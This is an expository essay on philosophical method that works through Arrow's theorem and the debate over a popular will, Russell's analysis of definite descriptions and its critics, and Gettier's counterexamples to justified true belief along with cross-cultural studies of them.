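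Weaker versions of independence allow the group's ranking to use more information. Marc Fleurbaey proposes that the group's ranking of two options may also depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as one of them. The group can then favour distributions in which nobody envies anyone else's share. Another version lets the group consider how many options a voter ranks between the two. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this version, the conditions Kenneth May used to characterise majority voting in 1952, and a requirement of consistency.

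We can also collect more information than rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so his rules use only the order of each person's preferences. In 1970 Sen let each person assign numbers to the options, and found that this alone does not remove the impossibility. Suppose Ann's welfare is 10 under option x and 0 under y, and Ben's is 0 under x and 6 under y. The total is higher under x. But if nothing determines how Ann's units compare with Ben's, we can equally double Ben's numbers, and then the total is higher under y. If we can compare people's welfare, new rules become possible, including the utilitarian rule of maximising the total and John Rawls's rule of giving priority to the worst off.

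A simpler addition is to let voters rate each option, for example as "good" or "poor". Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that the group can then rank options by median rating and meet versions of all Arrow's conditions, because each option's rating does not depend on the others. This assumes that voters mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards may differ in any way, the ratings contain no more information than rankings do, and a similar impossibility theorem returns. Ranking by median can also place an option that most voters prefer below another. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem does not cover ratings.

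Every rule that uses only rankings of three or more options provably breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions. Whether this is a serious defect in voting methods is disputed, because it depends on whether a good method must meet Arrow's independence condition and work for every possible combination of voters' rankings.

The same question arises when philosophers apply the theorem outside politics, with criteria in place of voters. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that it threatens the rationality of choosing between scientific theories by criteria such as simplicity, scope and fit with the data. Susan Hurley had already argued in the 1980s that the theorem does not apply to weighing moral values. A given value can rank two options in only one way, whereas a voter may change her mind about them, so there is no reason to require a rule that works for every possible profile.

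### Whether there is a popular will

Some early critics accepted Arrow's mathematics but doubted that it bore on economists' judgements about welfare. In 1952 Ian Little argued that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new social ranking, but we have no reason to require it to match the old one on any particular pair of options. Abram Bergson held that a judgement about social welfare expresses the values of the person who makes it, and is not the result of a voting procedure. Both can be understood as rejecting independence, since that condition connects the results for different profiles. This is a good reply for an economist who evaluates policies by an ethical standard, but not for someone who has to design a ballot.

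The political scientist William Riker drew a far more sweeping conclusion in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982): elections cannot reveal a popular will, and their value is that they let voters remove bad officials. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he defined populism as the view that the will of the people ought to be government policy, and that people are free when their wishes are law. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended*, sets out Riker's argument against it in two steps. First, reasonable voting methods can pick different winners from the same preferences, and by Arrow's theorem no method meets every reasonable requirement, so no single method is the correct way to find out what the people want. Second, even if a country settles on one method, voters can misreport their preferences and politicians can manipulate the agenda, so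 nobody can tell whether a result reflects what voters sincerely want.

Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003), where he spends eight of the 18 chapters arguing that manipulation is rare. Critics say that Riker's school had found only about a dozen cases of agenda manipulation in nearly 3,000 years of politics. Mackie examined them all and argued that in each case either no manipulation happened or the evidence for it is very weak. He also pointed out that an agenda setter needs to know what people prefer, which is a problem for Riker if votes cannot reveal people's preferences. Dowding considers the historical work the best part of the book but thinks Mackie's theoretical case is weaker.

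Dowding's objection starts from an example of Mackie's, in which five members of a business school and four teetotal theologians choose one drink for a reception. The business school members prefer beer to coffee, and the theologians rank coffee first and beer last. Beer wins a majority vote by five to four, but with six drinks on the list, coffee wins the Borda count by 40 points to 25. Mackie concludes that violating independence can be reasonable. Dowding adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school members rank them just below beer, the theologians rank them below everything else, and beer now wins the Borda count by 61 points to 56. Nobody's view of beer or coffee has changed, so the points do not measure how strongly people feel. Dowding argues that if we sympathise with the theologians, it is because we think a refusal to drink alcohol deserves special protection,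 not because the Borda count has found the general will.

This is a good argument against treating the Borda count as a measure of intensity. But it does not show that there is no popular will when most reasonable methods agree, which may be the usual case. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for cycles in surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. They converted respondents' ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale into rankings. In the 212 parliamentary elections, they found no cycle that left an election without a Condorcet winner. In the 41 presidential elections, they found one, in Peru in 2011, which disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, about 8,100 in all, and found cycles in five.

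They attribute this to voters' preferences being far from random. In the 2017 Dutch election, three parties were so close that small changes could have reversed two of the majorities. But a cycle would have required many more people with one particular ranking, which only 50 of the 938 respondents had. By contrast, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that in a model with random rankings, a cycle among some of the options becomes almost certain as the number of options grows.

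Results from actual ballots are similar. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates. Only about 74% of 22,309 polls on a free website had a Condorcet winner, although some of the others may have ended in ties.

These figures weaken Riker's case, but they concern elections between parties or candidates. He thought politicians could break up majorities by raising new issues, and a survey about parties cannot show how often that happens in a legislature. The figures also depend on how a Condorcet winner is defined. Barbaro and Kurella cite another study, which found that most of 196 parliamentary elections had no strict Condorcet winner, though every one had at least one party that no other party could beat.

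Part of Riker's argument does not depend on cycles. Barbaro and Kurella found that the Borda count picked the Condorcet winner in 93% of cases, but that the Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61% of elections under proportional representation. According to their data, Vicente Fox, who won Mexico's 2000 presidential election, would have lost to each of his main rivals in a two-way vote. So the voting method can greatly affect who wins, even without a cycle.

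A defender of the popular will can answer that the option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, the Condorcet winner, has the best claim to be what the people want, even if a poor voting method elects another. Arrow's theorem does not refute this, because majority voting could still give a clear answer for most of the profiles that actually occur. The defender still has to explain why the Condorcet winner should count when the Borda count favours another option, and to accept that sometimes there may be no answer.

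Mackie also attacked Riker's alternative. If election results are as arbitrary as Riker claimed, officials seem to have little reason to behave well, since they may lose whatever they do. Dowding answers that bad officials need only be more likely to lose than good ones. This is a fair defence, but it requires votes to depend on what voters think of officials, which means conceding that results carry some information about voters' views. Mackie argues again in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy* (2009) that Riker's liberalism fails.

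Riker's conclusion that elections cannot reveal a popular will is disputed. It depends on the premise that the people have a will only if one method can find it for every possible set of preferences, and Arrow's theorem does not support that premise.

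## Comparing an analysis with its rivals: Russell on definite descriptions

A definite description is a phrase such as "the present King of France" or "the author of *Waverley*". In 1905 Bertrand Russell proposed an analysis of sentences that contain such phrases. No theorem can show that an analysis captures what English speakers mean, so we have to judge it by whether it accounts for the facts better than its rivals. Russell's analysis handles the puzzles he designed it for very well, but it is less successful as an account of the word "the".

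### Three puzzles

In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) wrote that puzzles serve much the same purpose in logic as experiments do in physics, and he gave three that any theory of descriptions should be able to solve.

1. King George IV wanted to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*, a novel that Walter Scott had published anonymously. Scott was in fact the author. If two expressions stand for the same thing, we should be able to swap them without turning a truth into a falsehood. It would follow that George IV wanted to know whether Scott was Scott, which he surely did not.
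2. By the law of excluded middle, either the present King of France is bald or he is not. But if we listed everything that is bald and then everything that is not, he would be on neither list. Russell joked that Hegelians, who love a synthesis, would conclude that he wears a wig.
3. If A and B do not differ, we can truly say that the difference between A and B does not exist. But if this is a truth about the difference, there must apparently be such a thing after all. "The present King of France does not exist" raises the same problem.

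Russell knew of two earlier theories. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong held that every definite description stands for an object, including objects that have no being. Russell objected that such objects break the law of contradiction, since the round square would be both round and not round. Frege distinguished the meaning of a description from the thing it stands for, which deals with George IV's question. When a description had nothing to stand for, Frege assigned it an object by convention, so that "the King of France" stands for the empty set. Russell agreed that this need not cause logical errors, but he found it artificial.

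### The analysis and its two scopes

Russell's answer was that a description has no meaning by itself, and that we should explain the whole sentence in which it occurs. We already treat "nobody" in this way, because we do not look for a person called Nobody when we hear that nobody came. In Frege's quantifier notation, "The F is G" becomes

∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

This combines three claims:

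- at least one thing is F: ∃xFx
- at most one thing is F: ∀x∀y((Fx ∧ Fy) → x = y)
- whatever is F is G: ∀x(Fx → Gx)

For example, "The father of Charles II was executed" is true because Charles II had exactly one father and the English executed him. Russell was analysing a strict use of "the". He admitted that people speak of "the son of So-and-so" even when the man has several sons, but thought "a son" would be more correct.

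Let K stand for "is now King of France" and B for "is bald". "The King of France is not bald" then has two readings, depending on whether ¬ lies inside or outside the scope of ∃x:

- ∃x(Kx ∧ ∀y(Ky → y = x) ∧ ¬Bx)
- ¬∃x(Kx ∧ ∀y(Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

On the first reading, France has exactly one king and he is not bald, which is false. On the second, it is not the case that France has exactly one king who is bald, which is true. Russell gave a comic example of the same ambiguity. A guest seeing a yacht for the first time told its touchy owner, "I thought your yacht was larger than it is". The owner replied that it was not larger than it is. The guest meant that the yacht was smaller than he had expected, but the owner took him to have believed that it was larger than itself.

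### Solving the puzzles

"The King of France is bald" is false on this analysis, because France has no king. Its negation is the second formula above, which is true, so the law of excluded middle holds even though the king is on neither the list of bald things nor the list of things that are not bald. The first formula is not the negation of the original sentence, and the two can both be false.

"Scott is the author of *Waverley*" means that exactly one person wrote *Waverley* and Scott is that person. If s stands for Scott and W for "wrote *Waverley*", this is ∃x(Wx ∧ ∀y(Wy → y = x) ∧ x = s). No name in the formula corresponds to "the author of *Waverley*", so we cannot substitute "Scott" for it and infer that George IV was curious about whether Scott was Scott. "George IV wanted to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*" can also be read with the description taking wide scope,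 so that it means exactly one person wrote *Waverley* and George IV wanted to know whether that person was Scott. Russell noted that this would be true if the king had seen Scott in the distance and asked, "Is that Scott?"

Russell's analysis makes denials of existence simple. "The King of France does not exist" means ¬∃x(Kx ∧ ∀y(Ky → y = x)), or that it is not the case that exactly one person is King of France. This is a claim about how many people have a property, so there need not be a king for it to be about. Similarly, if A and B do not differ, "The difference between A and B does not exist" is true because nothing is the difference between them.

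Russell applied the same method to an old argument for the existence of God: the most perfect being has all perfections, existence is a perfection, and therefore the most perfect being exists. Under his analysis, the first premise includes the claim that there is exactly one most perfect being, so the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove.

Ordinary logic proves that the formulas have these consequences. Philosophers accept that the formulas give a consistent solution to the three puzzles without assuming objects that do not exist, but Frege's theory is another solution. The formulas apply to names such as "Hamlet" only if names are disguised descriptions, as Russell thought and Kripke later denied.

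### A paradigm of philosophy

*The Theory of Descriptions* (2006) ranks Russell's essay among the two or three most famous articles in twentieth-century analytic philosophy. The essay owes much of this fame to its method. "The King of France is bald" has the same grammar as "Louis is bald", but no part of Russell's formula for it corresponds to the grammatical subject. So a sentence's grammar can mislead us about its logical form, the structure that determines what follows from it.

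The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey called the theory a "paradigm of philosophy" in a 1929 note. He thought philosophers should produce definitions that clarify our thinking. These definitions mainly settle how we will use words in future, but unless our earlier thinking was hopelessly confused, they should also state what we meant all along. The theory of descriptions was his example of a definition that does this.

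The theory is accepted as a model of method. Philosophers and linguists who reject Russell's account of "the" still look for logical forms that differ from surface grammar and use scope to explain ambiguities. The best-known dissenter was P. F. Strawson, who ended his 1950 attack on Russell by denying that ordinary language has any exact logic. Few linguists who write formal rules for English would agree with him. Ramsey's further point, that the analysis gives what we meant all along, depends on the premise that Russell's formula has the same meaning as the English sentence, which Russell's rivals dispute.

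### Strawson and presupposition

Strawson argued in "On Referring" that Russell had confused a sentence with its use on a particular occasion. Strawson held that sentences have meaning, but only particular uses of them are true or false (Cohen 2008, lecture notes). A courtier of Louis XIV could have used "The king of France is bald" to make a true or false statement. Someone who said it today would refer to no one, and so would not make a true or false statement. On Strawson's view, the speaker presupposes that France has a king rather than asserting it, and the question of truth arises only if France does have one.

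In 1957 Russell replied that this was mostly a question of how one chooses to use the word "false". He imagined a country that bars from office anyone who considers it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. An atheist who claimed to be eligible because he considered this neither true nor false would, Russell thought, seem shifty. Stephen Neale argued in 1990 that other examples favour Russell, since "My mother is dating the present king of France" seems plainly false. By 1964 Strawson himself had accepted that some sentences of this kind are false, such as "Jones spent the morning at the local swimming pool" when there is no local swimming pool.

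Small changes to a sentence can alter the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) gives pairs that linguists and philosophers have collected:

| People hesitate to call this true or false | People tend to call this false |
|---|---|
| The present king of France read *Anna Karenina* | The present king of France wrote *Anna Karenina* |
| The present king of France heard about Goldbach's conjecture | The present king of France proved Goldbach's conjecture |
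| The present king of France is bald | The present king of France is a bald Nazi |

Kai von Fintel and Stephen Yablo suggest that we pretend France has a king and test the sentence against everything else we believe. We know that Tolstoy wrote *Anna Karenina*, so the second sentence in the first row still conflicts with our beliefs, but the first does not. Anders Schoubye objects that this does not explain the last row, since hardly anyone has a prior belief that rules out a Nazi king of France. He also points out that people can judge the same sentence differently in different conversations. "The present king of France is sitting in a chair" normally makes people hesitate, but it seems false if someone has just claimed that all the royalty at a party are standing. He thinks our judgements depend partly on whether the speaker is addressing the topic of the conversation.

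If Schoubye is right, these judgements cannot directly show whether a sentence is false or lacks a truth value. Most are also judgements that theorists make about the invented examples they discuss, so they are weaker evidence than a survey of many ordinary speakers would be.

Longer sentences provide better evidence against Russell. Suppose John believes that there is a ghost in his attic and wants it to be quiet. It seems wrong to report that he wants there to be exactly one ghost in his attic and for it to be quiet, since he may not want a ghost at all. Giving the description wide scope does not help, because the report would then imply that there is a ghost. A Russellian can reply that we assess a person's wishes against what they already believe. That reply does not carry over easily to questions. A parent who asks "Is my child making too much noise?" is not partly asking whether she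 has a child, so "Yes, you have a child" would not partly answer her. On Strawson's view, she takes the child's existence for granted.

### What the speaker means and what the words mean

In *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), Donnellan argued that Russell and Strawson had both overlooked a distinction. Suppose we find Smith's mutilated body and say "Smith's murderer is insane", meaning that whoever killed him must be insane. Donnellan calls this use of the description attributive. Now suppose Jones is on trial for the murder and behaving oddly in the dock, and we say the same words about him. Donnellan calls this use referential, because we use the description only to pick out Jones.

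If Smith in fact killed himself, we have called Jones insane in the second case, but no particular person in the first. Donnellan gives a similar example with a question. A guest at a party asks "Who is the man drinking a martini?" about someone whose glass contains only water, and another guest can still answer by naming him. But if the chairman of the Teetotalers Union asks the same question after hearing that someone is drinking a martini at the union's party, and nobody is, he is not asking about any particular man. Donnellan concluded that a speaker can say something true of a person with a description that does not fit him, which neither Russell's nor Strawson's theory allows. He suggested that the sentence was "pragmatically ambiguous", not that "the" has two meanings, though he admitted that he had only intuitions to support this suggestion.

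Kripke replied in 1977 by distinguishing semantic reference, which is what the words stand for in the language, from speaker's reference, which is what the speaker has in mind. Suppose someone sees Johnson raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for Jones, and says "Jones is really working up a sweat". The speaker meant Johnson, but nobody concludes that the name "Jones" sometimes stands for Johnson. We can treat the courtroom case the same way. If the defendant is innocent but insane, and the real murderer is sane, then "Smith's murderer is insane" is literally false, even though the speaker has conveyed the truth that the defendant is insane. This also explains why we feel pulled both ways about whether the speaker was right.

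Kripke's argument shows that Donnellan's examples are compatible with Russell's analysis, but not that the analysis is right, because Strawson's defenders can use the same distinction. Michael Devitt and Marga Reimer answer that people use descriptions to talk about particular things so regularly that this use must be part of the standard meaning of "the". Schoubye replies that the same reasoning would give "every" and "no" referential meanings too. Kripke's distinction also fails to explain one kind of case. Suppose a detective with no suspect says "The murderer of Smith is insane", when in fact a cult of madmen killed Smith. We hesitate over whether he was right, even though he had no particular person in mind.

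### Incomplete descriptions

Strawson also pointed out that we can truly say "The table is covered with books" although there are many tables. Russell's second claim, that at most one thing is F, seems to make this false. One reply is that the speaker has a fuller description in mind, such as "the table over there", but often several fuller descriptions would fit and there is no reason to choose one. A better reply is that context limits which things we are talking about. "Everyone came to the party" does not mean everyone alive, so Russell's account of "the" faces no more difficulty here than any account of "every". Neale adds that treating incomplete descriptions as referential would not solve the problem, since a detective with no suspect can say "The murderer is insane" without specifying whose murderer.

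Kripke thought that incomplete descriptions might pose a more serious problem for Russell than Donnellan's cases do. "I put the book on the book" is difficult because context would have to limit the first "the book" to one book and the second to a different one. Zoltán Szabó, and later Peter Ludlow and Gabriel Segal, proposed giving up Russell's second claim, that at most one thing fits the description. They held that "the" and "a" have the same literal meaning, so the speaker asserts only that she put a book on a book, and we work out from the context which books she means. This also helps with the case in which a cult murdered Smith, because the detective said something literally true, that at least one murderer of Smith is insane, while suggesting something false, that there was only one.

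Barbara Abbott objected that speakers can normally cancel what they merely suggest, but that "Russell was the author of *Principia Mathematica*; in fact there were two" sounds wrong. Ludlow and others can answer that the problem is the word "author", since "John went to the doctor; in fact, he went to two" sounds fine. The doctor example is a real difficulty for Russell, but it does not show that uniqueness is never part of the meaning of "the".

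### Familiarity, and languages with two articles

Irene Heim's 1982 dissertation developed an older idea, that "a" introduces something new into a conversation and "the" picks up something already introduced. In "A man and a woman came in. The man turned on the TV", the second sentence is about the man just introduced, however many men there are in the world. Heim compared a conversation to a file in which "a man" starts a new card and "the man" adds information to an existing one. This account works well for phrases like "the table" and "the book". It does less well when a stranger arrives in a town and asks to see the mayor, whom nobody has mentioned. He can say "the mayor" because towns normally have only one.

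In 2009 Florian Schwarz drew attention to languages that seem to use different forms for uniqueness and for familiarity. In German, one of his examples, a speaker going to see the mayor of the town can say *zum Bürgermeister*, merging the article with the preposition. To refer to a mayor already mentioned in the conversation, she would use the full form, *zu dem Bürgermeister*. This suggests that English "the" may cover two meanings, of which Russell's analysis describes at most one, but the English word could also have one broader meaning that includes both. Most Slavic languages have no articles, so people can evidently communicate uniqueness and familiarity without a word for "the".

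Studies from the 1970s of how children learn English found that they do not fully grasp the difference between "the" and "a" until about age nine. Children usually learn literal meanings early and learn later to work out what speakers suggest, so the finding fits the view that the difference is not part of the literal meaning. But this evidence is indirect, because a complicated literal meaning could also take a long time to learn.

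### Where specialists stand

Linguists and philosophers now defend several accounts of "the". Many treat existence, uniqueness or both as presupposed. Paul Elbourne defended Strawson's side in detail in a 2013 book. *Definite Descriptions* (Kürbis 2026), an entry in a linguistics encyclopedia, begins with Russell's analysis. It also covers the theories of Frege and Carnap, the criticisms by Strawson and Donnellan, and theories based on free logic, in which a term need not stand for anything that exists.

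Ludlow, a party to the dispute, concludes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article (last revised in 2022) that "the" and "a" do not directly express quantifiers or uniqueness. But he thinks Russell asked the right question, whether a sentence is about a particular thing or makes a general claim. Also in 2022, he and Sašo Živanović suggested that quantification comes from the structure of the whole sentence, not from single words such as "the".

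Russell's analysis is disputed as an account of the English word "the", but nearly all of the many competing theories agree about the simplest case. If exactly one thing is F, and the speaker has that thing in mind, then "The F is G" is true if that thing is G and false if it is not.

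## Judging a refutation by counterexample: Gettier and justified true belief

Russell's analysis of "the" survived many awkward examples because its defenders could explain them in other ways. But after Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief in 1963, most philosophers concluded that the analysis was false. They have not agreed on what should replace it.

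### The analysis and the counterexample

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, stated the analysis as follows. A person S knows that P if and only if

- P is true,
- S believes that P, and
- S is justified in believing that P.

The truth condition excludes false beliefs, such as the belief that Lisbon is in Spain. The belief condition excludes truths that a person does not believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, "belief" here means outright belief, which is more than thinking something likely. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses, so a gambler who feels sure that a coin will land heads does not know that it will, even if it does.

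Gettier attacked only the claim that these conditions are enough for knowledge, and left open whether each is necessary. He made two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as a detective may be when all the evidence points to an innocent man. The second is that if S is justified in believing P, P entails Q, and S accepts Q because she has deduced it from P, then S is justified in believing Q.

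One of his two cases goes like this:

1. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered Smith a lift in one.
2. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is. He picks a city at random and deduces "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona". This follows, because an "either … or" sentence is true if its first half is.
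3. By the second assumption, Smith is justified in believing this sentence.
4. In fact Jones has sold his Ford and is driving a rented car. By the first assumption, Smith was justified in believing otherwise.
5. By sheer coincidence, Brown is in Barcelona. So the "either … or" sentence is true.

Smith therefore has a justified true belief, but it seems clear that he does not know the sentence is true. His evidence is about Jones's car, while the sentence is true because of where Brown is.

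A defender of the analysis can reject the first assumption and hold that evidence justifies a belief only if it guarantees that the belief is true. Smith's belief is then unjustified, but so are most of the beliefs we count as knowledge about cars, colleagues or history. Rejecting the second assumption helps less, because some similar cases involve no deduction. In a case Russell described in 1948, a man looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is going, at a moment when it happens to show the right time. He simply reads the time and gets it right, but he does not know what time it is.

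In an even earlier case, from *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell imagined someone who believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B because he thinks the man was Balfour. The belief is true, but the man was Sir Henry Campbell Bannerman. Dharmottara, an eighth-century Indian Buddhist philosopher, described an observer who sees a dark cloud in the distance, takes it for smoke and concludes that there is a fire. People have just lit a fire there to cook meat, but it is not smoking yet, and the cloud is a swarm of insects attracted by the meat. Russell used his cases to show that true belief is not enough for knowledge. Gettier's contribution was to use such a case against an analysis that already required justification.

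### The repairs and the cases that broke them

Most philosophers who accepted Gettier's argument tried to add a fourth condition or replace the third. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) mentions dozens of proposals, none of which has won wide acceptance.

**No false premises.** In the same year as Gettier's paper, Michael Clark proposed that knowledge requires all of a person's reasons to be true. Smith reasons from the falsehood that Jones owns a Ford, so he doesn't know his conclusion on this proposal. Richard Feldman answered in 1974 with a case in which Smith reasons only from truths. Someone in Smith's office has shown him the papers for a Ford, drives one and has been honest in the past. From these facts, Smith infers directly that someone in his office owns a Ford. The man has deceived him and owns no Ford, but another colleague, about whose car Smith has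 no evidence, does. Smith's conclusion is therefore true, but he still doesn't know it.

The condition also excludes too much. In Ted Warfield's 2005 example, a speaker counts 53 people in his audience and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52, so his premise is false, but he surely knows that he has enough handouts.

**No undermining truths.** Others required that there be no truth that would destroy S's justification if she learned it. Smith fails this test, since learning that Jones has no Ford would destroy his justification. But suppose that you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, Tom's mother has said that he was miles away and that his twin brother John was in the library. If you learned only that she had said this, you would no longer be justified in believing that Tom took the book. In fact she is a habitual liar and John does not exist.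 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, who published the example in 1969, thought that you knew all along that Tom took the book. So only some undermining truths can rule out knowledge, and it is hard to say which.

Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that S knows that P only if the fact that P is causally connected, in an appropriate way, with S's belief. Brown's being in Barcelona has no causal connection with Smith's belief, so on this account Smith does not know. Goldman published the best-known problem for the account in 1976, crediting the example to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through a region where, unknown to him, the inhabitants have put up many barn façades that look just like barns from the road. He looks at one of the few real barns and thinks "That's a barn". The barn causes his belief in the usual way, yet many philosophers think he does not know, because he would have thought the same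 in front of a façade. Philosophers disagree more about this case than about Smith's.

Goldman next proposed that knowledge must come from a reliable process, one that usually produces true beliefs. Whether Henry's belief meets this condition depends on where we measure reliability. His eyesight distinguishes barns from other things almost everywhere, but on this road, with three façades for every real barn, it would mislead him most of the time. The process is unreliable if we count only this road, which is the result Goldman wanted, but reliable if we count the whole country or only the field with the real barn in it. No one has found a generally accepted rule for deciding how widely to measure.

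**Tracking the truth.** In 1981 Robert Nozick replaced justification with two conditions about what would have happened in other circumstances:

- if P were false, S would not believe that P;
- if P were true, S would believe that P.

Likewise, a good thermometer's reading would change if the temperature did. Smith fails the first condition because, if Brown had been in Boston, the "either … or" sentence would have been false and Smith would still have believed it. Henry fails it too, since a façade might have stood where the barn is, and he would still have believed it was a barn.

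Kripke showed that this theory can give absurd answers. Suppose that Henry's barn is red, and that nobody could have put up a red façade there. If there had been no red barn, Henry would not have believed that there was one, because any façade in its place would have been another colour. So by Nozick's conditions he knows that there is a red barn in the field, but does not know that there is a barn. In 1999 Ernest Sosa gave an example in which the first condition is too strict. He drops a rubbish bag down the chute in his block of flats and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He seems to know this, but if the bag had snagged on the way down, he would still have believed it.

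Sosa proposed a condition now called safety, that S's belief could not easily have been false. The belief about the rubbish passes this test, because bags hardly ever snag. But a theorem of arithmetic could not have been false at all, so a student's belief in one would also pass, even if she accepted it on the toss of a coin. Defenders answer that the student's method could easily have led her to a false belief about some other sum. They then have to say what counts as the same method, a problem much like deciding how widely to measure reliability.

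### Zagzebski's recipe

After thirty years of such exchanges, Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that the failures had a common cause. Suppose that an analysis defines knowledge as true belief plus some further condition x, and that a false belief can also meet x, if only rarely. Then we can build a counterexample in two steps:

1. Take a false belief that meets x well enough for knowledge. Since x normally leads to the truth, some piece of bad luck must be responsible for the error.
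2. Add a piece of good luck that makes the belief true without affecting how well it meets x.

The result is a true belief that meets x but is true only by luck. Zagzebski applied the recipe to Alvin Plantinga's theory, on which x is roughly that a person's faculties are working properly in suitable surroundings. In her example, Mary has good eyesight and often recognises her husband in his usual chair in dim light. One evening the man in the chair is his brother, whom she believes to be in Australia. Her eyes are working as well as usual and nobody is trying to fool her, but her belief that her husband is sitting in the living room is false. If her husband is also sitting on the other side of the room, where she hasn't noticed him, her belief is true, but it is not knowledge.

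Another of her cases also avoids false premises. A patient has all the symptoms of virus X and very high levels of antibodies against it, and no other known virus fits. Dr Jones concludes that he has virus X. In fact an unknown virus is causing his symptoms, and his antibodies are left over from an old infection, because his body chemistry keeps them unusually high. But he has also caught virus X, too recently for it to have caused any symptoms or antibodies. Dr Jones's belief is therefore true, and all her evidence is accurate, but she does not know that he has the virus.

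Requiring that no further evidence could undermine the diagnosis might exclude this case, but it would also prevent any false belief from meeting x, because there is always some further evidence against a false belief.

Zagzebski saw three ways out. We can say that justification guarantees truth, which few philosophers have accepted. We can make justification almost completely independent of truth, so that even a well-justified belief is true mostly by luck, and accept that Smith knows. Or we can add to the analysis a condition that rules out luck, but then we have to explain what luck is. Later, in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), she defined knowledge in terms of acts of intellectual virtue, in which a person reaches the truth because of her virtues. Such acts guarantee truth, so the recipe does not apply. But the definition depends on what "because" means, and it is not clear whether Henry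 identifies the barn because of his good eyesight or because he was lucky in where he stopped.

The recipe does not show that every analysis must fail. It does not apply to Goldman's causal condition, because the fact that P can cause a belief only if P is true. It also does not apply to Nozick's first condition, because if S believes that P, and would not believe it if P were false, then P is true. Other kinds of examples caused problems for those proposals. The recipe also relies on the judgement that a belief true only by luck is never knowledge, which anyone who defends the old analysis will question.

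### Knowledge as basic

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson concluded that philosophers should stop looking for an analysis of knowledge. Everything red is coloured, but nobody expects to define "red" as "coloured and …" without using the idea of red in the second half. Similarly, whoever knows something believes it truly, but it does not follow that knowledge is true belief plus a further ingredient. He regards knowing as a state of mind in its own right and uses it to explain other things. For example, he holds that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows.

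Williamson argues partly that knowledge explains behaviour better than true belief does. A burglar who spends all night ransacking a house may do so because he knows that there is a diamond in it. If he had only a true belief, perhaps because someone had falsely told him that a diamond was under the bed when there was one in a drawer, he might have looked under the bed, found nothing and gone home. One can reply that his determination comes from strong evidence from several sources, and that a strong justified belief would keep him searching just as long. Williamson also argues that decades of attempts to analyse knowledge have failed. This is weak evidence, because philosophers have found few satisfactory analyses of any ordinary concept, including ones that nobody takes to be basic.

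Williamson's proposal, usually called "knowledge first", does not tell us how to decide a doubtful case such as Henry's, and he thinks we should not expect it to. This will not satisfy someone who hoped to learn what knowledge consists of, but that is no reason to think the proposal false. What knowledge is remains disputed. No single analysis has the support of most specialists, and neither does the view that knowledge has no analysis.

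### Whether other people share the judgement

The refutation depends on philosophers being right when they judge that Smith does not know. If "know" is an ordinary word, it matters whether other competent speakers would agree.

In 2001 Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* that many people would not share Gettier's verdict. They told students at Rutgers University about Bob, who believes that his friend Jill has an American car because she has long owned a Buick. Bob doesn't know that a thief has taken the Buick and that Jill now has a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill's car is American or only believes it.

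| Background of students | Number | "Really knows" | "Only believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% | 74% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% | 43% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% | 39% |

They concluded that philosophers who appeal to "our" intuitions about knowledge may be describing only their own culture. They also checked whether students were using "know" loosely, as people do when they say "I just knew my horse would win". Hardly anyone in any group said that a man with a "special feeling" about a coin really knows how it will land. But the two Asian groups were small, and the story is flawed because a student could suppose that Jill always buys American cars, in which case Bob's evidence is still relevant to the Pontiac.

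Later studies did not find the same difference. Jennifer Nagel and colleagues found none between ethnic groups in 2013, though they had only 24 East Asian participants. Hamid Seyedsayamdost found none in 2015. That year Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan retested the story of Bob and Jill and found no evidence of a cultural difference. FORRT's register of replications, in its entry *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, lists their study as a failure to reproduce the original finding. John Turri gave 27 Indian participants one of the original stories in stages, so that they could follow what happened, and 85% denied that the character knew.

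Machery and colleagues ran a more ambitious test in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, using local languages. In one of their stories, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, has not come home. He phones a hospital, which confirms that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. She is a different Mary Jones, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. The researchers surveyed 521 people and kept the answers of the 245 who thought the characters' beliefs justified in every story, since otherwise the cases would not be counterexamples. Asked whether the character knows, or only feels that he knows but does not actually know, between 65% and 95% of them said he does not know, in every Gettier case and every country. The four countries did not differ significantly.

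The simpler question, whether he knows or doesn't know, produced one exception. More than 60% of the Indian participants, who answered in Bengali, said that he knows. Machery and colleagues suggest that the Bengali verb *jáná* covers both knowing and something closer to believing. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The more explicit question also has a weakness. When Nagel used a similar one, Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman objected that her method of questioning pushed people towards denying knowledge.

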